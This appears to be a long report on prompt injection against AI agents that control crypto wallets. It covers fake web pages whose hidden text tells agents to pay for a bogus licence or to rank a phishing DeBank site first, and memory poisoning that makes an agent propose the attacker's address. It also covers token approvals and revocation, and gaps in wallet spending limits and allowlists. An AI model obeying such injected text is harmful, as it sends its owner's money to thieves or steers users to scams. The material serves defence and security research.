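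That page was the fake library documentation that offered a $3 licence as the fix for an error. The scammer filled it with terms that developers search for when an installation fails, so that it would rank highly. The scammer hid the demand for money from human visitors by putting it in the page's structured data (a description in a standard format that search engines read) and in a block of text positioned far off the screen. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary text, although this depends on how developers built the agent.

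An agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ETH to a fixed address. After an ETH payment, the page's code generated a fake licence key. The key could help hide the fraud, because the agent could then report a successful purchase, and its owner would see what looked like a small software expense.

People who visited the page could also see the same payment options, so this was an ordinary scam as well as an injection. Zscaler traced it to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account has ten repositories that link to similar websites. Judging by their names, the repositories offer tools for jobs people might give an agent, such as booking restaurants, watching for new sneakers and applying for visas.

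### Why the scam address does not reveal a victim

The Ethereum address on the page had received payments, but they were larger than 0.0012 ETH. Zscaler infers that the scammer may have used the address in earlier attacks. So these payments don't show that any agent fell for the page. Even a payment of exactly 0.0012 ETH could have come from a human developer rather than an agent.

The blockchain record doesn't rule out victims either, because card payments through Stripe don't appear on it and the other websites in the campaign may have used other addresses. The number of agents that paid is unknown and could be zero.

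Some reports claim more than this evidence supports. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, whose text is AI-generated, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses" and classifies the harm as realized. SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, suggests the same, but the only completed payments in the article took place in Zscaler's sandbox.

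*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, also gives little evidence of whether the attacks it describes succeeded. Unit 42 found live web pages with hidden text meant to start unauthorized transactions or lead agents to fraudulent payment links. Across all the attacks it observed, it counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions. It graded attacks by the attacker's goal because defenders had little information about which techniques succeeded. In its most prominent example, hidden text was meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use.

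Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against these attacks, so they would gain from naming a victim if they had one. Their research is good evidence that criminals are attempting them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools for such attacks.

### Small payments and spending limits

A scammer has good reasons to demand as little as $3. Suppose an owner lets an agent spend 100 USDC a day and asks to confirm any payment above 20. The agent could pay for 33 fake licences in a day without breaking either rule. Even an owner who notices the payments might not investigate, since finding out what a $3 licence was for can take more than $3 worth of someone's time.

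The scammer would need 50,000 payments of $3 to make $150,000, the lowest estimate for the DRB theft. A page that search engines show to thousands of agents could in principle bring in that many payments, and each additional visitor costs the scammer almost nothing.

If an agent normally pays only a few cents at a time over x402, its owner could set a tighter limit, such as 50 cents per payment. That limit would have blocked the payment for the fake licence, but it would also block payment for a genuine $3 licence. An allowlist of recipients avoids this conflict because it doesn't depend on the size of the payment, though someone must add each honest new seller to the list.

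### A fake DeBank site that asked agents for a recommendation

In the second campaign that Zscaler found, the scammer copied the name of the cryptocurrency tracker DeBank and registered a web address ending in "auction", but didn't ask for money. Hidden text told language models to treat the site as the official one, to rank it first for searches about logging in to DeBank or downloading its wallet, and not to mention the word "Auction".

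The intended victim was probably a person who asks an AI assistant where to log in. This kind of attack works even if the assistant has no wallet, because the assistant only has to send the person to a site the scammer controls. Many fake cryptocurrency sites ask visitors to connect a wallet and sign an approval, but Zscaler doesn't report that this one did, or that anyone lost money there. If a visitor did sign an approval, the blockchain would contain no trace of the assistant's part in it.

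### No documented theft through an injected approval

No publicly documented theft from 2025 or 2026 is known to involve an agent granting a token approval because of injected text. The DRB and AIXBT thefts were transfers, and the scam page that Zscaler tested also requested a direct payment.

Two statements about the 14 Bankr wallets mention approvals, but neither shows that the attacker held a token allowance. Bitcoinist writes that the attacker pushed through "unauthorized transaction approvals". It names no token, spender or allowance, and the phrase could mean only that the system agreed to the transactions. Bankr also advised users to revoke existing approvals if they couldn't move their assets, which is a sensible precaution after any break-in.

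Attackers may have had little use for approvals in the known cases. Grok's wallet already held the DRB, and one transfer was enough to take 3 billion. The attacker may also have been unable to request an approval, since CryptoSlate lists transfers, swaps, sponsored fees and token launches among the functions of Bankr's wallets, but no tool for approving a spender of the user's choice. However, Grok's wallet had been collecting trading fees, so a lasting allowance could have been worth more than a single transfer.

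Thieves can also exploit allowances without deceiving an AI agent, by finding flaws in smart contracts or persuading people to sign approvals on fake websites. On 6 May 2026, two days after the Grok theft, an attacker took $1.4 million through the trading service Ekubo. According to QuillAudits, the attacker used a flaw in Ekubo's contracts to trigger "transferFrom" on a victim's tokens 85 times in one transaction.

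The largest systematic count of agent incidents also suggests that attacks account for a minority of the reported harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The other 10 include attacks of any kind, not only cryptocurrency theft. Unauthorized spending can also occur with no reported injection, as when an OpenAI agent spent someone else's test coins in June 2026.

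That count depends on what victims and journalists make public, and many of the reports contained errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records after checking them against more detailed sources, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. The conflicting accounts of the AIXBT theft contain similar errors.

A theft through an injected approval would be especially easy to misreport. The agent could grant the allowance weeks before the money disappeared, and the attacker would make the withdrawal from another account, so the owner might reasonably suspect a stolen key. To find the real cause, an investigator would have to search public records for an earlier "approve" transaction, or a submitted permit, that named the thief's address as the spender. Proving that injected text had caused the approval would also require the agent's logs from when it signed, which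 the operator might have deleted by the time of the investigation.

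## Approvals left open on Ethereum and how they are cancelled

There is no public case yet of an AI agent granting an allowance to a thief, but people have done so for years, and Ethereum's ledger records what happened next. Token contracts treat an agent's approval exactly as they treat a person's, so these records are a good guide to what an injected approval would do once signed. They are much less useful for estimating how often agents grant approvals or forget to cancel them.

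### What people did with 25 million approvals

To count approvals, Wang and colleagues downloaded every Ethereum transaction up to 31 July 2021 and kept those whose data field began with the four-byte code for "approve". NFT contracts use the same code, so the researchers checked each contract and removed the NFT approvals. That left 25.4 million approvals from 4.9 million accounts. About 15.2 million of them (60%) were unlimited. Another 23% were for amounts above 2^248, so a looser definition of "unlimited" would put the share near 83%.

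Only 0.45 million approvals (1.8%) set an allowance to zero, revoking it. Limited allowances can run out without being revoked, so this low share alone doesn't prove neglect. However, owners granted about 34 unlimited approvals for every revocation of any kind.

The researchers then compared allowances with balances for USDC, DAI and USDT, another dollar token. Of the 2.1 million users they counted across the three tokens, 97% had left an allowance open. About 22% of all users had an open allowance and also held some of the token, so a spender could have taken money at once. Another 75% had an open allowance but no balance at that moment.

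These figures show who could have taken money, not who was likely to. Most of the spenders were probably honest, and 35% of all approvals went to a single contract belonging to the exchange Uniswap.

Wang and colleagues also compiled a history of each user's approvals and the application's withdrawals for ten popular pairs of application and token. They counted a history as good practice if the user approved exactly the amount the application later spent, or revoked an unlimited approval after the last trade. Only 2,475 of about 1.5 million histories (0.2%) qualified. In about 20%, the user approved the application but it never spent anything, so any allowance still open served no purpose.

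The 0.2% covers ten pairs, not all of Ethereum. It reflects website design as much as users' carelessness, because the applications Wang and colleagues examined requested unlimited approvals by default. An agent could do better than these users, since a developer can program it to approve exact amounts or revoke after every trade, however many trades it makes. But a developer can just as easily program it to give unlimited approvals and never revoke them, and every copy of the agent will then repeat the mistake.

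### Newer counts and the missing census of agents

In *Approve Once, Regret Forever*, Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues (2025) found 78.6 million Approval events on Ethereum up to March 2024. These are the log entries that a token contract writes when someone sets an allowance. The two studies counted different things, so their totals don't show that approvals had tripled since 2021. Events also record approvals made inside larger transactions or through permits, and some tokens write one whenever a spender uses an allowance.

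*WalletProbe* (2025), a test of browser wallets, reports 1,146,213 unlimited approvals granted on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, or more than 3,000 a day. The count doesn't show whether the 60% share has risen or fallen, because that would also require the total number of approvals in the same year.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count for agents. The researchers used a public on-chain registry to randomly sample agents that offer services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools. They then looked up the agents' linked wallets on Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain. Of 605 wallets, 445 had sent at least one transaction in the first seven months of 2026.

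| Study | Network and period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ethereum, to July 2021 | "approve" transactions | 25.4 million, 60% unlimited |
| Ruaro and colleagues | Ethereum, to March 2024 | Approval events | 78.6 million |
| *WalletProbe* | Ethereum, April 2024 to April 2025 | Unlimited "approve" transactions | 1.15 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain, January to July 2026 | Transactions from 445 agent-linked wallets | 8,146 approvals among 87,359 transactions |

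The agent-linked wallets therefore sent 18 approvals each on average. Jin and colleagues sorted transactions by the function they called, so their count doesn't show the amounts, the spenders or how many allowances are still open. They could not classify 52% of the transactions, some of which may also be approvals. A registry listing also doesn't prove that a language model controls the wallet. The researchers used the owner's address when the registry listed no separate wallet for an agent.

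No published census of agents' open allowances is known. One could be built from the registry and the allowances, which are both public, but it would be hard to determine which wallets a language model controls. Even a complete census wouldn't show which approvals had followed an injection.

Many agents probably have no allowances. *Signed but Unbound* (2026), which compares the authorizations that agents sign, classifies the standard x402 payment as naming the payee, fixing the amount and leaving no allowance behind. Forgotten allowances are therefore a danger mainly for agents that trade, lend or otherwise use smart contracts.

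### Two routes from an approval to a theft

In the first route, the owner approves a thief's address to spend their tokens. On 2 December 2021, an attacker altered the website of Badger, an application for earning returns on bitcoin-backed tokens. Visitors using the site normally received requests to approve addresses the attacker had inserted. Many signed, and Wang and colleagues put the loss at $120 million. An approval caused by prompt injection would work in much the same way. The owner trusts the tool, an attacker changes the approval it requests, and the owner's signature is genuine.

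In the second, the owner approves a legitimate application and an attacker later finds a flaw in its contract. Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, lost about $44.5 million of its users' tokens this way in January 2022. Its contract called a token's permit function to check that the owner had agreed to a withdrawal. Some tokens, including WETH, have no such function, but calling it on WETH doesn't cause an error. The contract treated the lack of an error as consent and withdrew tokens using allowances that the owners had granted long before.

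An agent can lose money by this second route without any prompt injection. Each unlimited approval it grants in legitimate trading is safe only while the application's code is secure. Ruaro and colleagues count at least 22 prominent attacks of this type since 2020, with losses of $65 million. They also built a program that searches approved contracts for such flaws and tries to write a working attack. It succeeded against 410 contracts. The researchers checked 50 of these by hand and found them all vulnerable.

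Whether a flawed contract is worth attacking can change daily as token owners approve it, revoke approval, or receive money. In March 2024, the program could construct attacks on 275 owners. Repeating the exercise for every half-day over roughly the previous two years brought the total to 1,491 exposed owners. An application may have held an allowance for a year without a theft only because attacking it was not yet worthwhile.

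### The SwapNet theft of January 2026

A theft on 25 January 2026 shows how soon an approval can be abused. Matcha Meta is a trading application that compares prices across several services, including SwapNet. By default, the application routed approvals through a contract that let a service use them for only one trade. Users could switch this off and approve SwapNet directly, often for an unlimited amount. According to Revoke.cash's *SwapNet Hack*, a flaw in SwapNet's contracts let anyone use them to move tokens that users had approved.

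Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* reports that 18 users lost $13.43 million, about $13.34 million of it from one user on Base. The attack began 12 blocks, or about 24 seconds, after that user's approval. Matcha Meta thinks the attacker probably already knew about the flaw and was waiting for a large enough balance. SwapNet paused its contracts on Base 45 minutes later, by which time the attacker had taken a total of roughly $90,000 from 17 more users on three blockchains.

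Published figures for the theft differ slightly. The Block's *Matcha Meta users hit in $13.4 million SwapNet contract exploit* (2026) gives 20 users instead of 18. Some outlets reported $16.8 million, but Matcha Meta says that sum includes a separate $3.4 million theft from Aperture Finance.

The usual advice is to revoke an approval after finishing with an application. This would have helped the user who lost $13.34 million only if the trade and the revocation had both gone through within those 24 seconds. Approving only the amount of the trade would have limited the loss to that amount. Users could not have judged the code themselves because SwapNet had not published it, according to Verichains' *SwapNet Exploit Analysis*. Matcha Meta has since removed the option to switch off one-time approvals.

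### Yearly losses to phishing signatures

Scam Sniffer, a security firm, tracks "wallet drainers", the kits that criminals install on phishing websites to get visitors to sign harmful transactions. It counted losses of $295 million in 2023, $494 million in 2024 and $83.85 million in 2025, when there were 106,106 victims. It calls these figures lower bounds and attributes part of the 2025 fall to quieter markets and to thieves moving to methods it can't track.

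The totals include ordinary transfers as well as approvals. Scam Sniffer lists the type of signature for the 11 thefts of more than $1 million in 2025. Seven involved a lasting permission (an approval, a permit or the equivalent for NFTs), and these account for $15.6 million of the $23 million stolen in the 11 thefts, or about two-thirds. Two used the new account delegation and two were transfers. The largest theft, at $6.5 million, used a permit. The 11 thefts make up only 27% of the year's losses, and the rest may have a different mix.

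Most victims lose far less. Check Point Research found that one drainer, Inferno, had hit more than 30,000 wallets in six months and taken at least $9 million, an average of about $300 per wallet. Some of its contracts worked only once or lasted only briefly, which kept them off the blocklists that wallet software uses to warn users.

None of these counts separates people from software. Scam Sniffer would count an agent that signed a permit on a phishing site as one more victim. Programs do get robbed. In an article about the dangers of approvals, the wallet maker imToken gives the example of a trading bot that lost $7.5 million.

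### How quickly owners revoke and thieves return

*Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 403 combinations of owner, token and application for 30 days after six public incidents. After the October 2023 theft from the trading bot Unibot, all 44 open allowances for its token went to zero. Half reached zero within 5 hours and 35 minutes, and the last took nearly 21 hours.

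One wallet bought the token again while its allowance was still open, and the thief took the new tokens 60 seconds later. The wallet bought more, and the thief took those after 84 seconds. Neither theft needed a new approval, and the speed suggests that the thief was watching the wallet, probably with software.

In the other five incidents, owners cancelled only 15 of the 253 sampled allowances within 30 days. This was partly reasonable, because in four of those incidents the application had already closed the faulty function and many people wanted to keep using the application. An owner whose agent has approved an attacker can't expect a similar fix, because nobody will repair the attacker's contract.

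Sheng and colleagues examined Multichain separately and found that 11 of 20 sampled allowances were still open after 30 days, all on accounts holding none of the token. Nearly two weeks after the flaw became public, 1.4 WETH entered and left one account within a single block, so the account's end-of-block balance stayed at zero throughout. Someone other than the owner used the old allowance to transfer the WETH out, but the researchers could not establish whether this was a theft or a rescue.

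### Stopping the agent and finding its allowances

An owner who suspects a malicious approval should first stop the agent by taking away its ability to sign transactions, because closing the chat window is not enough. An agent that keeps running may approve the attacker again right after the owner revokes the approval. Its transactions also use the same nonce sequence as the owner's, so one of them could displace the revocation.

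The owner also should not ask the agent to carry out the rescue. If its memory contains a false record about recipients, it might send the rescued money to the attacker. Before changing the memory, the owner should copy it and the logs, since these may be the only evidence of what caused the approval.

The next step is to find every open allowance. A token contract can't list an owner's spenders, because its "allowance" function checks only one owner and one spender at a time. Searching Approval events for the owner's address returns the token and spender in each event, and tools such as Revoke.cash do this automatically.

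Approval events help identify which pairs of token and spender to check, but they don't reliably show the current allowance. Sheng and colleagues checked 20 events from Unibot's token and found that 18 recorded a spender using an old allowance, not an owner granting a new one. WETH, by contrast, writes no Approval event when a spender uses an allowance. The owner therefore needs to call "allowance" for each pair to get the current amount.

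This search has to cover every blockchain where the agent could sign. Each has its own token contracts, so revoking an allowance on Base doesn't affect one on Ethereum. Revoke.cash's page on the SwapNet theft lists 12 networks. The search should also include tokens the wallet doesn't currently hold.

The owner can identify the malicious approval by matching each approval to a tool call in the agent's logs and checking what task it served. A blocklist isn't enough, because drainers such as Inferno use new contracts. The owner also shouldn't ask a language model to sort the list, since the tokens' names could contain injected instructions. Some revocation websites are fake, so the owner should check that the transaction sets an allowance to zero before signing it.

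### Whether to revoke or move the money first

A revocation and a transfer each take one transaction, and an attacker may withdraw at any moment, so the order matters.

| Situation | First action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One known malicious allowance | Revoke it | Protects both the present balance and later receipts |
| Several malicious spenders for one token | Move the token | One transfer protects the balance from all of them |
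| A permit that the attacker may not have submitted yet | Move the token | Setting the allowance to zero doesn't cancel the permit |
| Empty wallet that expects payments | Revoke | The spender can take tokens as soon as they arrive |
| Stolen private key | Move everything | The thief can grant new allowances |

Suppose a company's wallet holds 1,000 USDC and receives 400 a day. If its agent has approved one attacker, a single revocation solves the problem, while moving the 1,000 USDC would leave each day's receipts exposed. If the agent can also sign messages and its logs are missing, the company can't rule out a signed permit it doesn't know about, so it should move the money first.

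The owner can send both transactions at once with consecutive nonces, and they will run in that order. However, if the first offers too low a fee, the second gets stuck behind it. The money should go to an address that neither the agent nor its signing service controls, and a person should check that address against a source outside the agent.

To revoke an approval, the owner calls "approve" with the same spender and an amount of zero. Reducing the allowance isn't enough, because the attacker may collect both the old amount and the new one. Ruaro and colleagues point out that revoking requires no cooperation from the approved application, so it works even after the application's website has shut down.

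The attacker can also see the revocation while it is pending and try to withdraw first. *Signed but Unbound* states that a revocation stops a withdrawal only if it enters a block first. The owner can improve the odds by offering a higher fee, or by using a service that passes transactions privately to block builders, so that the attacker doesn't see the revocation until it has taken effect.

### Paying the fee when a sweeper is watching

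Revoking an approval on Ethereum or Base costs a small amount of ETH. Other networks charge fees in their own currencies, so an owner who holds only ETH may be unable to revoke an approval on BNB Smart Chain, which requires BNB. Agents' wallets often hold little besides USDC, particularly if an intermediary pays their fees, and an owner may discover during a theft that the wallet lacks the currency needed to revoke.

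Adding ETH to the wallet is safe if the attacker has only a token allowance. Some thieves run a sweeper, a program that watches a wallet and takes whatever arrives, but a sweeper that relies on an allowance can take only the approved token. If the new ETH disappears too, the attacker must have greater access, such as the private key or a hostile delegation of the account, and revoking token allowances will not be enough.

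In that case, the owner needs a way to pay transaction fees without leaving ETH in the wallet. Some block builders accept a bundle of transactions that must run together in a fixed order. The first sends ETH to the wallet from another account, and the next uses it to move the tokens out, so the sweeper cannot act in between. Clearing a delegation is simpler because the owner can sign the authorization and let another account submit it and pay the fee.

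If a token has the ERC-2612 permit function, an owner without ETH can also cancel an approval by signing a permit that sets the allowance for the attacker's address to zero. Anyone else can submit the permit and pay the fee. Submitting it also uses up the nonce, which invalidates any hidden permit with the same nonce. Smart-contract wallets that can't sign these permits don't have this option.

### Permits, Permit2 and delegated accounts

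An unsubmitted permit leaves no trace on the blockchain, so the owner has to search the agent's logs for every message it signed. If the logs are incomplete, using up the current nonce with a zero permit is a cheap precaution. Permits that an agent signed for the same token before anyone submitted one normally share a nonce, in which case a single cancellation invalidates them all. An unsettled x402 payment is less of a risk because it can cost the owner only the stated amount, once.

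If the attacker got permission to spend a token through Permit2, the fastest response is to revoke Permit2's approval for that token. This also blocks Permit2 spending of the token by anyone holding a signed permission that has not yet been submitted onchain. Before restoring the approval, the owner should cancel the attacker's permission in Permit2's records and invalidate any unused signatures.

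An owner should clear a hostile delegation before revoking any token allowances, because the attacker's code can grant a new allowance as soon as the owner cancels the old one. After clearing the delegation, the owner should search the Approval events again for allowances that the code granted in the meantime. A single signed delegation can be valid on every blockchain that supports the feature, so the owner should check each network separately. Scam Sniffer's two cases from August 2025, in which victims lost a total of $2.54 million, show that thieves began using delegations within months of their introduction.

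### Cleaning the memory and checking the result

A token contract does not prevent an owner from approving the same spender again. Sheng and colleagues found six cases in which tokens arrived while an application's allowance was zero, the owner then granted a new approval, and the application spent the tokens. Those owners may have had good reasons, but an agent with a planted record would grant the new allowance to the thief.

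The owner therefore has to remove both the false record and the agent's true record of the malicious approval before letting the agent sign again. The agent may also still be able to read the original injected text in an invoice in its inbox, a reply on X or the name of a token in the wallet. Clearing the agent's whole memory is safer than deleting suspicious entries by hand. The owner can then have the agent prepare a typical trade from an empty wallet and check which spender it proposes.

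The last step is to confirm the result on the blockchain rather than rely on the agent's report. Once the block containing the revocation is final, the owner should call "allowance" again for every pair of token and spender. A transaction that the wallet lists as sent may have failed or never entered a block.

Other people's announcements don't reliably show whether an approval has been cancelled. One hour and 42 minutes after the Unibot theft became public, an account linked to Unibot posted that revocations were complete. The post didn't specify which wallets it covered, and more than half of the 44 allowances that Sheng and colleagues tracked were still open at that point.

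Sheng and colleagues recommend watching an allowance until it is zero or there is solid evidence that the dangerous function has been closed, and checking again whenever a new approval appears. If the approved address belongs to the attacker, only a zero allowance is enough. An automatic alert for new Approval events from the wallet would also help the owner notice if the agent's memory was still contaminated. Judging by SwapNet, though, the owner can't count on having more than a few seconds to respond to an alert.

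## Tests of the checks between the agent and the signature

An owner may have only seconds to revoke an approval and can't reverse a transfer at all, so it is safer to stop either one before the wallet signs it. Wallet makers offer several checks to do this, but some that stop an injected transfer let an injected approval through.

| Check | Injected transfer | Injected approval |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | Works if the person sees the recipient and knows the right address | Works if the screen also shows the spender and the amount |
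| Limit on outgoing value | Caps the loss | Misses it, because no tokens leave |
| Limit that also counts approvals | Caps the loss | Caps the allowance |
| Allowlist of contracts | For a token, checks the token's contract but not the payee | Checks the token's contract but not the spender |
| Allowlist of recipients and spenders | Blocks payments to strangers | Blocks approvals of strangers |
| Exact-amount approvals | No effect | Limits the allowance to the amount of one trade |
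| Simulation | Shows tokens leaving, but not whether the recipient is the right one | Shows it only if the software reads allowances as well as balances |
| Second model as reviewer | May notice that the payment doesn't fit the task | May notice an unknown spender or an unlimited amount |
| Conditions in the wallet's contract | Cancel a transaction that costs more than expected | Cancel one that leaves too large an allowance, but can't stop later withdrawals |

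### Spending limits that ignore approvals

A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody recognises the attack. The wallet adds up the transfers made in a given period and blocks any that would take the total above the limit. Wallet makers have to decide whether an approval, which gives permission to take money, also counts as spending, and current products differ.

Circle's agent wallets count approvals of USDC and of EURC, Circle's euro token, toward the limit at their full amount. But approvals of other tokens don't count, according to Circle's instructions for calling contracts. An agent that sells WETH could therefore grant an unlimited allowance over its WETH without using any of its limit. If the owner sets no limit, Circle applies one of 100 USDC a month.

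Coinbase's *Policy Engine* describes rules that accept or reject a transaction before signing. One kind of rule, "ethValue", checks only the amount of ETH in the transaction's value field, which is normally zero when an agent sends or approves USDC. Coinbase's *EVM Policies* includes a sample policy called "Limit transactions to 2 ETH" whose only condition is that ethValue limit. A wallet with only this policy would block a transfer of 3 ETH but sign an approval for unlimited USDC spending.

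Another Coinbase rule, "netUSDChange", adds up the dollar value of the assets that a transaction transfers or exposes the sender to losing. The mention of exposure suggests that approvals count, though Coinbase doesn't explain how it values an unlimited one. Coinbase ignores this rule on testnets, so developers can't test there whether it would stop an injected approval.

Customers of the wallet company Cobo authorise an agent's work through "pacts", which each set the rules for one task. According to Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions*, a token-amount limit on contract calls counts only the blockchain's native currency, so it doesn't stop token approvals. Cobo also offers dollar limits but doesn't specify how they value approvals. If no market price is available for a token, the system skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed, according to Cobo's *Spend limits*.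 An owner whose agent holds obscure tokens therefore needs limits in units of those tokens as well.

MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a limit on the value that can leave the company's Agent Wallet in any 24 hours. MetaMask estimates this value by simulating each transaction. It lists transfers, swaps and deposits as counting toward the limit but doesn't list approvals, and it excludes signed messages such as those for Permit2. MetaMask tells owners to rely on their allowlists for transactions it can't simulate. MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes an optional "Beast Mode" that has neither allowlists nor this limit, so the main remaining check is a scan for known threats.

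| Limit | What it counts | Does it count an approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, transfer limit | USDC and EURC | Yes for these two tokens, no for others |
| Coinbase, "ethValue" | ETH in the value field | No |
| Coinbase, "netUSDChange" | Dollar value transferred or exposed | Apparently, but not on testnets |
| Cobo, token amount on contract calls | Native currency | No |
| Cobo, dollar amount | Dollar value of the operation | Not specified |
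| MetaMask, 24-hour outflow | Simulated outflow of tokens | Not listed, and it excludes Permit2 signatures |

Limits can also block legitimate trades. If an agent swaps 10 USDC for ETH and then swaps that ETH for DAI, MetaMask counts $20 of outflow, although the wallet still holds nearly all of its original value. An owner may have to raise the limit to allow ordinary trading, which also raises the amount an attacker could take.

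### Allowlists that check the contract but not the spender

Wallet software can compare an address with a list without interpreting any language, so persuasive wording can't change the result. Cobo's *AI-specific risks* explains that the company's policy engine reads the contract, function and parameters of a request, not the text that led the agent to make it.

Circle's contract allowlist checks only which contract the agent calls, not the payee or spender named in the transaction's data field. If USDC is on the list, the agent can approve any spender unless the owner adds a separate recipient rule, which also checks the spender. Circle's recommended setup has a transfer limit and a contract allowlist but no recipient rule, so injected text could still make the agent approve the attacker's address as a spender, though only up to the limit.

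If an agent only pays invoices, its owner can leave USDC off Circle's contract allowlist. Circle then blocks USDC approvals but still allows plain transfers. A trading agent needs approvals, so it also needs the recipient rule.

Coinbase's basic address rule has the same weakness, because it checks only the transaction's recipient field. One of the sample allowlists in Coinbase's documentation contains the address of the USDC contract on Base. A wallet with that policy could call the contract to pay or approve anyone. A developer can prevent this with the "evmData" rule, which can check the function, the spender and the amount. Coinbase applies the first rule that matches, so the order also matters. If a rule that accepts all small ETH amounts comes first, Coinbase won't check those transactions against a stricter rule about spenders.

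Cobo's rules can also check an approval's spender and amount. Cobo's guide is therefore incomplete in calling narrow contract allowlists the "primary defense against prompt injection". Allowlists stop calls to a malicious contract, but an injected approval calls a legitimate token contract and passes the attacker's address as the spender.

A sample pact in Cobo's *Submit and manage pacts* shows how one rule can undermine another. The pact lets an agent buy $500 worth of ETH a week. One policy permits calls to a single Uniswap contract on Base. A second, named "deny-excessive-spending", sets dollar limits on calls to any contract on Base. Under Cobo's rules, an operation proceeds if it matches at least one policy and no limit or review condition stops it. The second policy therefore lets the agent call any contract on Base within the dollar limits, not just the Uniswap one. Only a dollar limit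 could then stop an injected approval, and Cobo doesn't specify whether it would.

Some owners can avoid these problems by giving the agent fewer abilities. Coinbase describes a wallet in which an agent can pay for x402 services but can't send USDC to an address of its choice or change its own limits. An attacker would have to pose as a paid service and stay within the limit for each call. MetaMask shows how to let an agent call only USDC's "approve" function, with a fixed spender and an amount of zero, so that it could revoke that spender's allowance but not grant one.

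If each approval must match the exact amount of the trade, an honest exchange has no allowance left after the trade. The rule does not stop the agent from approving the attacker's address, so it must be combined with a list of permitted spenders. An allowance also remains open if the agent sends the approval separately and the trade then fails. On some networks, MetaMask combines the approval and the trade in a single call, so that either both take effect or neither does.

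### What a person can add

A person may have information that these checks lack. The bookkeeper in the earlier example may remember that the company never ordered the goods, or can phone the supplier to ask whether its address has changed. Human confirmation is therefore most valuable for a first payment to a new address, which an allowlist can only refuse.

The user has to see what the wallet will sign: the token, the amount, and either the full recipient address for a transfer or the spender for an approval. A screen that only asks the user to approve USDC for a trade looks the same whether the spender is an exchange or a thief. For an approval, the amount shown has to be the allowance itself. Curve and Yearn displayed the amount of the current trade instead.

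The source of the displayed address also matters. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a Princeton article about the research on ElizaOS, d'Oleire Uquillas describes an agent whose memory had been corrupted. It asked for permission as instructed, but offered the attacker's address as the default. The user then has to catch the error unaided, and most people can't recognise a supplier's 42-character address. A better screen would compare the address with a supplier list that the agent can't edit, and warn the user if it doesn't match.

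The approval request should reach the person outside the conversation with the agent, because a false record in that conversation can pass for consent, as it did in the CrAIBench tests. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a wallet that holds a flagged transaction until the owner approves it through a phone notification or an email link. The phone notification is safer if the agent can read the owner's email. Circle also emails a code to confirm changes to its limits, so an agent with access to that mailbox might be able to confirm a change itself.

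Cobo's pacts reduce the number of approval requests by letting the owner approve a whole task at once. The owner sees the agent's description of its intent and plan and the rules that will apply, and can tighten the rules before agreeing. An attacker who has steered the agent may have influenced the description, so the owner should judge the pact by its rules. Cobo's *Review and approve pacts* warns that pacts need human approval only after the owner links the wallet to Cobo's app. Until then, the agent counts as the owner and its pacts take effect automatically, so an injected agent could set its own limits.

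### How Proof-Gated Signing checks a transaction

Many wallets simulate a transaction before signing it, by running it on a copy of the blockchain and reporting what would change. MetaMask, for example, displays balance changes, approvals and fees. Ghosh points out that a simulation reflects the blockchain at the time of the check, but the real transaction runs later. In between, an attacker can move a price, replace the code of an upgradeable contract or raise the fee that a token charges on transfers. Ghosh calls this change "state drift" and designed Proof-Gated Signing to deal with it.

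Besides the guard, which holds the key, the system has a smart-contract wallet that holds the money. Each proposal goes through these steps:

1. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the current blockchain.
2. It records the effects, including changes in balances, any allowance that remains open, and the owners of contracts that belong to the wallet.
3. It applies fixed rules. Money sent to ordinary accounts may go only to listed payees, within a cap for each. No spender outside a trusted list may keep an allowance. The wallet must keep ownership of its contracts, and tokens without a known price may not move.
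4. It checks that the wallet gets fair value for what it gives up, and that total losses in the session stay within $5,000.
5. It writes conditions for the real transaction. For example, the wallet must receive at least 99% of the tokens it received in the simulation, and no checked allowance may be larger than it was there.
6. It signs the transaction together with these conditions. The wallet's contract carries out the transaction, tests the conditions, and undoes everything if any of them fails.

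Payments to listed payees don't count as a loss in step 4. For everything else, the test is

loss ≤ 3% × value leaving the wallet + $25

If the agent swaps 10,000 USDC, the guard allows the wallet to lose up to 0.03 × 10,000 + 25 = $325 to fees and poor prices. A fake exchange that returned 1% of the value would cause a loss of $9,900, so the guard would reject the swap. The guard checks this limit for every price within 0.5% of a reference price, using a solver, a program that searches for any combination of prices and outcomes that would break the rule. In step 5, the solver must also confirm that every outcome the conditions allow passes the value test.

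An approval on its own passes this test, so the guard has to catch a malicious approval in step 3 by comparing the spender with a list.

### Results on 260 scripted scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on a private blockchain, with a wallet holding about $1.85 million in simulated assets. The tests covered 26 kinds of scenario, 14 harmful and 12 harmless, each with ten variants that used different amounts. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence, more than $1 went to the attacker or was destroyed, or a contract changed owner. A script for each scenario specified the transactions that a possibly misled agent would propose, so the results measure the checks, not how easily a model is fooled.

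| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 of 140 (71.4%) | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation with policy checks | 81 of 140 (57.9%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 (93.6%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

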